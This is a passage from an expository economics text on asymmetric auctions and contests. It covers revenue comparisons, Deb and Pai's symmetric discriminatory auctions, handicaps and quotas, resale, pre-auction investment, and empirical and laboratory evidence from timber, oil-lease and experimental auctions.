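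The second-price auction can earn more than the first-price auction if the weak bidder often has no interest in the item. Suppose that Bob's value is uniform on [0,1], and that Alice's is too, except that half of the time she has no use for the item. At any positive value, both have the virtual value 2v − 1, so the seller wants the bidder with the higher value to win, as happens in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, Bob knows that he often has no competition and never bids more than 1/3, compared with 1/2 against an identical rival. Alice bids more than he does at the same value, so she sometimes wins when his value is higher. The first-price auction raises 0.150 on average and the second-price auction raises 0.167. Maskin and Riley identified the general case, in which the weak bidder's distribution is the strong bidder's with some probability moved to the lowest value.

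With more bidders, the ranking is less clear. *Ranking Asymmetric Auctions with Several Bidders* (Kirkegaard, 2016) shows that the ranking can depend on the number of bidders and the reserve price, although there is always a range of reserve prices at which the first-price auction earns more.

Differences between bidders cost the seller money in both formats. *The Effect of Bidders' Asymmetries on Expected Revenue in Auctions* (Cantillon, 2000) compares each auction with a benchmark that has identical bidders and the same distribution of the highest value. The benchmark always raises more. For Alice and Bob it raises 0.486, more than either auction in the table.

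### Rules that ignore names

Agents can use different strategies under symmetric rules, as Alice and Bob's first-price auction shows. But if agents are identical, a designer who cares about average revenue or total welfare loses nothing by using symmetric rules. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1]. The seller offers the item to Alice for 0.60 and, if she declines, to Bob for 0.50. This raises 0.39 on average. The seller could instead treat them alike by tossing a coin to decide who gets the first offer. What was optimal for Alice in that role is also optimal for Bob, so average revenue is still 0.39.

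The same argument works for any mechanism and any number of identical agents, with the roles assigned at random. Agents may have to learn their roles before they act. In the auctions with entry costs, for example, bidders would need to know who has the low cutoff before deciding whether to enter. If agents only have to report their types, and honesty is optimal in every role, they do not need to know their roles.

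Averaging an auction's rules over agents' names can reduce revenue when the agents come from different groups, because Bob would sometimes get the terms designed for Alice. Myerson's optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive. If Alice's values are uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], Alice can win only if her value is above 1/2, and Bob only if his is above 1 and exceeds hers by at least 1/2. The expected revenue is 0.646, compared with 0.557 from a second-price auction with the best single reserve price, 0.75.

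Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, proved that when bidders differ, a seller can always achieve the optimal revenue with rules that don't depend on the bidders' identities. In the auctions they consider, everyone submits a number, the highest number above a reserve wins, and payments depend only on the numbers. Riley and Samuelson had concluded in 1981 that an optimal auction for such bidders must depend on their identities.

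In their example, one bidder, Alice, has a value uniform on [1,2], and the other, Bob, has a value uniform on [2,4]. The payment rule makes it optimal for each to bid their virtual value, which is 2v − 2 for Alice and 2v − 4 for Bob. Alice's bids are then uniform on [0,2] and Bob's on [0,4]. A bidder who bids b, for b up to 2, pays 5b/2 + b²/4 if the other bid is below 1 and receives b/2 otherwise. A bid above 2 costs 2.50.

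These rules do not depend on bidders' names, but Alice and Bob pay different amounts on average for the same bid because they face different opponents. Half of the time Alice bids below 1, while Bob does so only a quarter of the time. A bid of 1 therefore costs Bob 1.125 on average and Alice 0.3125. Alice wins a quarter of the auctions, although her value is never higher than Bob's. Average revenue is 2.17, compared with 2 from the best second-price auction with a fixed reserve.

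By Deb and Pai's theorem, this method works unless two bidders have the same distribution of bids and must pay different amounts on average for the same bid. One exception is a subsidy that exactly cancels the difference between two groups. Suppose Alice's values are uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [1,2], and the seller wants Alice to win whenever his value exceeds hers by less than 1. Their bids would then have the same distribution, so no rule that ignores names could charge them different average amounts for the same bid. A slightly larger or smaller subsidy would work.

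The payments in such auctions can be hard to accept. If Bob's value is 2.75 and Alice's is 1.40, they bid 1.50 and 0.80. Bob wins and pays 4.31, more than the item is worth to him, and Alice receives 0.40 for losing. *Symmetric Auctions* (Deb and Pai, 2013) shows that the seller cannot get the optimal revenue in this example if nobody may pay more than their value. Bob bids 2 when his value is 3, and the optimal revenue requires him to pay 2.50 on average for that bid. But Alice also bids 2 when her value is 2, so under this limit a rule that treats both bidders the same could not charge more than 2 for that bid.

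A ban on payments to or from losers also rules out the optimal auction here. Bob is half as likely as Alice to bid below any level up to 2, so Alice's average payment for a bid of 2 would have to be half of Bob's. The optimal auction requires payments of 0.75 and 2.50, which are not in that ratio. The method also assumes that the seller and the bidders know all the value distributions, and that the bidders play the intended equilibrium even if other equilibria exist.

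Some jurisdictions, including California and Michigan, prohibit preferences based on race or sex in public contracts. Deb and Pai conclude that requiring symmetric rules does little by itself to prevent unequal treatment, and that restrictions on payments are more effective. Chen and Knyazev (2025), in *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, impose a stricter requirement that the outcomes themselves be free of discrimination. They find that the seller then does best with a second-price auction whose reserve price for the top bidder depends on the losing bids.

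The case for discriminating against strong bidders also assumes a fixed set of bidders. Jehiel and Lamy (2015), in *On Discrimination in Auctions with Endogenous Entry*, study auctions in which bidders enter until they expect to earn no more than they could elsewhere. The seller should then treat these bidders alike, whether strong or weak, and discriminate only against bidders who would always take part.

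### Handicaps, head starts and quotas

Contest organisers often favour weaker contestants openly. A handicap reduces a strong contestant's score by a fixed percentage, a head start adds a fixed amount to a weak contestant's score, and a quota reserves prizes for a group. Supporters argue that closer competition makes everyone work harder. Critics reply that strong contestants may give up and that favoured ones need less effort to win. Virtual values help to decide between these arguments, because total effort in an all-pay contest is equivalent to revenue in an auction.

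In the earlier contest, Alice's values are uniform on [0, 1/2] and Bob's on [0, 1], and total effort averages 0.217. If the organiser halves Bob's score, he needs twice as much effort for each point, so he competes like someone whose value is half as high. He and Alice are then evenly matched. His average effort rises from 0.133 to 0.167, hers stays at 0.083, and the total rises to 0.250. The best handicap is slightly larger, but it adds only another 0.001 to the total.

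A head start works even better in this contest. If Alice starts with 0.26 points, Bob gives up when his value is below 0.41 but works harder when it is higher. His average effort rises to 0.222, while Alice's falls to 0.038. As the critics say, Alice works less and Bob sometimes gives up, but total effort still rises to 0.260.

The same handicap can also reduce effort, depending on why the weaker contestant is weak. Suppose that Bob's values are uniform on [0,1] and Alice's are too, except that half of the time she does not want the prize. Without a handicap, total effort averages 0.150. Halving Bob's score reduces it to 0.111, and doubling his score raises it to 0.167. Alice and Bob have the same virtual value at any given positive value, so effort is highest when the contestant with the higher value wins. Even without a handicap, Alice sometimes wins when Bob has the higher value, and handicapping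 Bob makes this more frequent.

Quotas can also raise or lower total effort. Suppose that two pairs of contestants compete for two prizes of 1/2, and that all their values are uniform on [0,1]. If the prizes are open to everyone, total effort averages 0.40. If the organiser reserves one prize for each pair, the average falls to 0.33, because each contestant has only one rival.

Now suppose one pair's values are uniform on [0,10]. With open prizes, these two strong contestants barely compete with each other, since there are two prizes and an effort of 1/2 is enough to beat both weak contestants. Average total effort cannot exceed 1.50. With one prize for each pair, the strong contestants must compete for the same prize, and average total effort rises to 1.83.

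### Resale

Bidders in a first-price auction bid differently when they anticipate resale. If Alice wins and Bob values the item more, she can sell it to him, which might correct the auction's mistake.

Isa Hafalir and Vijay Krishna showed in 2008 that, when two bidders compete in a first-price auction and the winner can offer to sell the item to the loser, both have the same distribution of bids, even if their values have different distributions. To see why, suppose that Alice and Bob make the same bid, that Bob's value is higher, and that Alice would offer him the item at price p if she won. Winning instead of losing is worth p to Alice, because she can resell the item at that price. It is also worth p to Bob, because it saves him from buying the item from her. They therefore have the same incentive to raise their bids, and since their top bids are the same, their bid distributions must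 be equal.

If Alice's values are uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], Alice bids the same with value v as Bob does with value 2v. If she wins with value v, she knows that his value is below 2v, so her best resale price is 1.5v. Both therefore bid as if their values were uniform on [0,1.5] and there were no resale. Alice bids three quarters of her value and Bob bids three eighths of his. Their bids have the same distribution, so an observer who saw only the bids would think that they were identical bidders with a shared strategy.

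Resale raises average revenue from 0.459 to 0.500 but slightly lowers efficiency. The final owner's value averages 1.0625, compared with 1.0628 without resale, because Alice wins more often and sometimes asks too high a price to resell the item.

### Bidders who choose their own distributions

So far, the groups have been fixed in advance, but bidders can often improve their own value distributions before an auction, for example by investing in better technology. Quint and Kojima (2024), in *Symmetric Equilibrium in Pre-Auction Investment*, let identical bidders secretly choose their distributions, each at a known cost. They prove that the investment game has an essentially unique symmetric equilibrium, though it may require bidders to randomise. The equilibrium investment strategy is the same for every auction format in which the bidder with the highest value wins when bidders are identical,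 including first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions.

Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and each can pay 1/3 to make their own value uniform on [0,2]. In a second-price auction, investing raises a bidder's average payoff by 0.417 if the rival has not invested and by 0.250 if the rival has. In the symmetric equilibrium, each invests with probability 1/2, which makes the expected gain equal to the cost. Neither knows whether the other has invested, so in the auction both face the same mixture of two distributions and can use the same strategy.

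The auction format does not affect a bidder's gain from investing when the bidders' expected distributions are identical. A bidder's utility depends only on how often each of its types wins, and these probabilities are then the same in all the formats. Quint and Kojima point out that this result requires independent values, secret investment, and investments that affect only the investor's own value.

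The formats differ when the bidders are expected to invest differently. The second-price auction also has an equilibrium in which only one bidder invests, with a total surplus of 0.75 after costs, compared with 0.71 in the symmetric equilibrium. The first-price auction has no such equilibrium in this example, whatever the cost of investing. The bidder who is expected to invest gains 0.355 from doing so, but the other would gain 0.368 from investing secretly, because its rival expects a weak opponent and bids less. So whenever investing is worthwhile for the first bidder, it is also worthwhile for the second.

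Bidders may prefer to invest less if their rivals can see the investment. Quint and Kojima cite a 2004 result by Arozamena and Cantillon that, under some conditions, first-price auctions lead to less investment than second-price auctions when investment is visible, because rivals bid more aggressively against a bidder they know to be strong.

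## Evidence from experiments and auction records

The records of a sealed-bid auction usually show what each firm bid, but not what the item was worth to it. To estimate these values, economists assume that the firms were in equilibrium and work backwards from the bids. They also assume that firms with the same observable traits used the same bid function. Identical bidders in a first-price auction with independent private values must do so in equilibrium. But the firms may have known about differences between them that the records don't show.

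### From bids to values

Many studies use a method from a 2000 paper by Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, as Hortaçsu and Perrigne (2021) describe in *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions*. It takes the earlier equilibrium condition for two groups and solves it for the value. A member of Alice's group who bids x must have the value

v = x + 1/[(a − 1)p(x) + b q(x)].

As before, a and b are the sizes of Alice's and Bob's groups. The slope at x of the logarithm of a member's chance of bidding below x is p for Alice's group and q for Bob's. An economist with records of enough similar auctions can estimate both slopes directly, without solving differential equations. *Asymmetry in first-price auctions with affiliated private values* (Campo, Perrigne and Vuong, 2003) developed this approach for two types of bidder whose values may be affiliated.

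Each firm makes only one bid per auction, so the economist has to combine bids from different firms and auctions to estimate p and q. If Alice's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], as before, an economist who treats them as identical and pools their bids will get the wrong values.

| Bid | Alice's value | Bob's value | Estimate from pooled bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
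| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| 0.667 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The economist would conclude that nobody values the item at more than 1.20. A common check on such estimates is whether the implied value rises with the bid. It does here, so the check would not reveal the mistake.

Some auction records omit the bidders' names. Lamy examines what an economist can still learn from them in *The Econometrics of Auctions with Asymmetric Anonymous Bidders*. The calculation is simple with two independent bidders. In the example, 58% of all bids are below 0.40, and both bids are below 0.40 in 32% of auctions. The two bidders' probabilities of bidding below 0.40 must therefore average 58% and multiply to 32%, so one is 71% and the other is 45%. Repeating this calculation at every bid level recovers both bidders' distributions, but doesn't identify which one is Alice's.

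Differences between the items for sale cause a similar problem if the bidders can see them and the economist can't. In Milgrom and Weber's example, where both values come from [0,1] or both from [1,2], a bidder with value 1.50 bids 1.25. An economist who assumed that values were independent would infer a value of 2.00 from this bid, because the low bids in the other auctions make 1.25 look much higher than the rival bids it faces. Campo and colleagues' method uses only the rival bids that occur alongside bids of about 1.25 and gives the correct value of 1.50.

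### Mills and loggers

The US Forest Service sells the right to harvest timber in both sealed-bid and open ascending auctions. Some bidders are mills, which can process the timber themselves, and others are loggers, which can't. *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011) studies sales in Idaho, Montana and California. Hortaçsu and Perrigne report that the sealed-bid auctions attracted 10% more loggers and raised 6% more revenue than the open ones.

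Athey and colleagues model mills and loggers with separate value distributions, with mills' values tending to be higher. Firms learn their values only after paying to enter, and each group has its own entry cost. Most of the effect of auction format came from entry. With the set of bidders held fixed, the format made little difference, even though the groups differed considerably. Loggers were more willing to take part when bids were sealed, which fits Maskin and Riley's result that weak bidders prefer first-price auctions.

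Athey and colleagues assume that all mills share one bid function and all loggers share another, but they test this only indirectly. They recovered values from the sealed bids and found that the model could explain how much the sealed and ascending auctions differed. This is a useful test because bids in an ascending auction with private values don't depend on the rivals' groups. A good fit supports the group bid functions only together with the rest of the model, including its account of entry.

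Auction models with entry can also have several equilibria. Hortaçsu and Perrigne describe a 2016 study by Roberts and Sweeting of a government bailout of timber firms in 1984. To avoid multiple equilibria, Roberts and Sweeting assumed that mills and loggers had the same entry costs and equally informative early signals of their values, so that the groups differed only in their average values. They estimated that revenue would have been 11.1% lower without the insolvent firms, most of which were mills. If firms had no information about their values before entering, the model would predict higher revenue without one of the entrants. The sign of the estimate therefore depends on assumptions about entry as well as on the difference between the groups.

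### Joint bids for oil leases and entrants in road building

Campo and colleagues applied their method to auctions of offshore oil and gas leases, where some firms bid alone and others bid jointly. They assumed that bidders within each group used the same bid function, but did not require the two groups' functions to differ.

Even if joint and solo bidders differ, joint bidding may not be the reason. Hendricks and Porter studied leases off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979 and found that small firms mostly bid jointly with large ones. A joint bid may therefore reflect the partners' size or access to capital as well as their combined information.

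A bigger difficulty is that the oil under a tract is worth much the same to everyone. Hendricks, Porter and Tan found in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that the bids fit a model with common values. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win such an auction, so bidders who ignore this "winner's curse" pay too much. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna found common values, affiliated information and hidden differences between tracts together in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*. They add that ignoring the hidden differences obscures the evidence for common values.

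In a timber auction with common values, inverting a bid gives the tract's expected value to a bidder whose strongest rival has made the same bid. This value falls as the number of bidders rises, because tying for the highest of ten bids is stronger evidence that one's own estimate is too high than tying for the higher of two. With private values, the number of bidders doesn't affect the result. Hortaçsu and Perrigne report that Haile, Hong and Shum used this difference in 2006 to test for common values in Forest Service auctions. Haile, Hong and Shum found no evidence of them where the winner pays for the timber actually harvested, and mixed evidence where the winner pays a lump sum.

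The inversion also fails if bidders aren't playing best replies. *Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts* (2025) reports that bidders could have doubled their expected payoffs by tripling their bids, if their rivals' bids had stayed the same. In equilibrium, no bidder could gain this way. Collusion is one possible explanation, since colluding firms keep their bids low even though each could gain by bidding more.

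Such bids distort the estimates. Suppose that Alice's rival has a value drawn uniformly from [0,1] and bids half of it, while Alice has a value of 0.90 and bids only 0.15. Tripling her bid to 0.45 would raise her expected payoff from 0.225 to 0.405. An economist who assumed that her bid was a best reply would infer a value of 0.30, a third of the true one.

Road construction auctions, in which the lowest bid wins, provide a more direct comparison of bids. De Silva, Dunne and Kosmopoulou (2003) found that entrants bid more aggressively than incumbents and won with significantly lower bids. Their test compared the two groups' bids, and a difference in bids does not by itself show a difference in strategies. An entrant may bid less because its costs are lower or because it accepts a smaller profit at the same cost, and only the second would require a different strategy.

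### Weak and strong bidders in the laboratory

Experimenters assign bidders' values, so they can compare bids made at the same value. Güth, Ivanova-Stenzel and Wolfstetter (2005), in *Bidding behavior in asymmetric auctions*, recruited 110 participants in Berlin for eight sessions. Each participant was either a weak bidder, with values drawn uniformly between 50 and 150, or a strong bidder, with values drawn uniformly between 50 and 200, and kept that role throughout. Everyone knew both ranges. In the first phase, each participant bid in 24 first-price and 24 second-price auctions against randomly chosen opponents.

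The equilibrium has the same form as the one for Alice and Bob. At a value of 100, the weak bidder should bid 75.9 and the strong one 74.2, a difference that would be hard to detect. At 150, the weak bidder should bid 110 and the strong one 94.5.

| First phase | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bidders' average shading, first-price | 21% | 19% |
| Strong bidders' average shading at values up to 150, first-price | 24% | 22% |
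| Average price, first-price | 90.5 | 103.9 |
| Average price, second-price | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Weak bidder's average profit, first-price | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Weak bidder's average profit, second-price | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Strong bidder's average profit, first-price | 32.5 | 22.8 |
| Strong bidder's average profit, second-price | 36.1 | 35.4 |
| Bidder with the higher value wins, first-price | 93% | 84% |
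| Bidder with the higher value wins, second-price | 100% | 88% |

Weak bidders did bid closer to their values, and the gap of three percentage points was about what theory predicts. The evidence for this difference is moderate. Güth and colleagues treat each session as a single observation because its participants bid against one another. Strong bidders shaded more in seven of the eight sessions, which would happen 3.5% of the time if the roles made no difference. In the second phase, they did so in five of seven sessions, which would happen by chance 23% of the time.

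The shape of the bid functions fits the predictions less well. In theory, strong bidders' bids should rise more slowly at high values and weak bidders' bids should rise faster. Strong bidders followed this pattern in every session of the first phase, but weak bidders did so in only a quarter.

Average shading was close to the prediction, yet first-price auctions raised much more revenue than predicted. About two thirds of the bids were above the equilibrium level, and most of those below it came from bidders with low values, who rarely win. The resulting revenue advantage for the first-price auction was 16.8, compared with a predicted 1.6. Most of that advantage probably did not come from the difference between the groups, because first-price auctions also raise more than theory predicts in experiments with identical bidders.

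In theory, weak bidders should also earn more in the first-price auction, but because of the overbidding they earned nearly twice as much in the second-price auction. In the second phase, participants could pay for the right to choose the format. Weak bidders who won this right chose the second-price auction 60 times out of 75, and strong bidders who won it did so 89 times out of 104.

Bidders shaded their bids by almost the same amount in all three phases, even as they gained experience. Experience helped more in second-price auctions, where the share of auctions won by the bidder with the higher value rose from 88% to 94%.

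The source of an advantage can also affect how people bid. Grimm, Mengel and colleagues ran procurement auctions in which a bidder could invest in lower costs before bidding. As theory predicts, subjects invested less before first-price auctions than before second-price auctions. In a control treatment, the experimenters gave one bidder the cost advantage. Subjects bid differently depending on where the advantage came from, although only its size should affect equilibrium bids.

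### Risk aversion

Risk aversion could explain high bids in first-price experiments. Hortaçsu and Perrigne cite a 2005 study in which Bajari and Hortaçsu fitted several models to experimental bids, including models of learning and of bidders who make mistakes. The results favoured risk aversion. But risk aversion cannot fully explain Güth and colleagues' results, because it would raise bids at low values as well.

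In field data, risk aversion is difficult to separate from high values because either can explain a high bid. Campo, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2011) had to assume a form for the utility function, among other restrictions, to separate them. Using sealed bids for Forest Service timber, they estimated a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.278. At that level, a bidder's utility is its profit raised to the power 0.722, and the profit implied by any given bid is 27.8% smaller than for a risk-neutral bidder. For example, with two bidders whose bids are uniform on [0, 1/2], a bid of 0.40 implies a value of 0.69 instead of 0.80.

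If mills and loggers had different attitudes to risk, an economist who assumed risk neutrality would mistake part of that difference for a difference in values. Ascending auctions help separate the two because risk aversion doesn't affect bidding in them when values are private. In 2008, Lu and Perrigne combined data from ascending and sealed-bid auctions and again found that timber bidders were risk-averse.

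### Identical subjects in different roles

Market entry experiments give identical subjects a reason to behave differently. In *Learning, Information, and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2005) had groups of six play the same entry game repeatedly. Entering paid more than staying out only if few others entered. The game has a symmetric equilibrium in which everyone randomises and asymmetric ones in which some players always enter and the rest stay out, as in the earlier entry game between two firms.

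When subjects could see each other's past choices, their groups settled into an asymmetric equilibrium fairly quickly. Groups with minimal information began to approach equilibrium only after close to 100 rounds. The asymmetric outcome fits the earlier analysis of Alice and Bob's entry decisions, where the shared cutoff was unstable if the same two bidders kept responding to each other.

Persistent differences between subjects do not establish an asymmetric equilibrium, because some people may just like taking risks. The number of regular entrants in each group helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the market has room for two and a third of all people enter habitually, whatever the others do. A random group of six would then contain exactly two habitual entrants only 33% of the time. If nearly every group ends up with two regular entrants, the subjects must be adjusting to one another.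 Moving subjects to new groups would also test this, since habitual entrants would keep entering even when the new group already had enough entrants.

In one of Güth and colleagues' sessions, weak bidders in first-price auctions shaded their bids by 36% on average, while in another they shaded by 11%. The two groups were probably not playing different equilibria, because the first-price auction has only one when bidders are risk-neutral. The group that shaded by 36% also bid below value in second-price auctions, where bidding one's value is optimal. Its weak bidders shaded by 20% there and its strong bidders by 9%. Its members may have misunderstood the rules or tried to keep prices down together. This was also the only session in which weak bidders shaded more than strong ones.

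Contest experiments have found another kind of split. *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) tested Moldovanu and Sela's theory of prizes. Average effort was consistent with the theory, but individual effort did not rise smoothly with ability. Subjects with low ability made little or no effort, while those with high ability worked harder than predicted. Müller and Schotter attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Because the split follows ability, the subjects could all be using the same strategy, with a jump in effort at some level of ability that the standard solution does not have.
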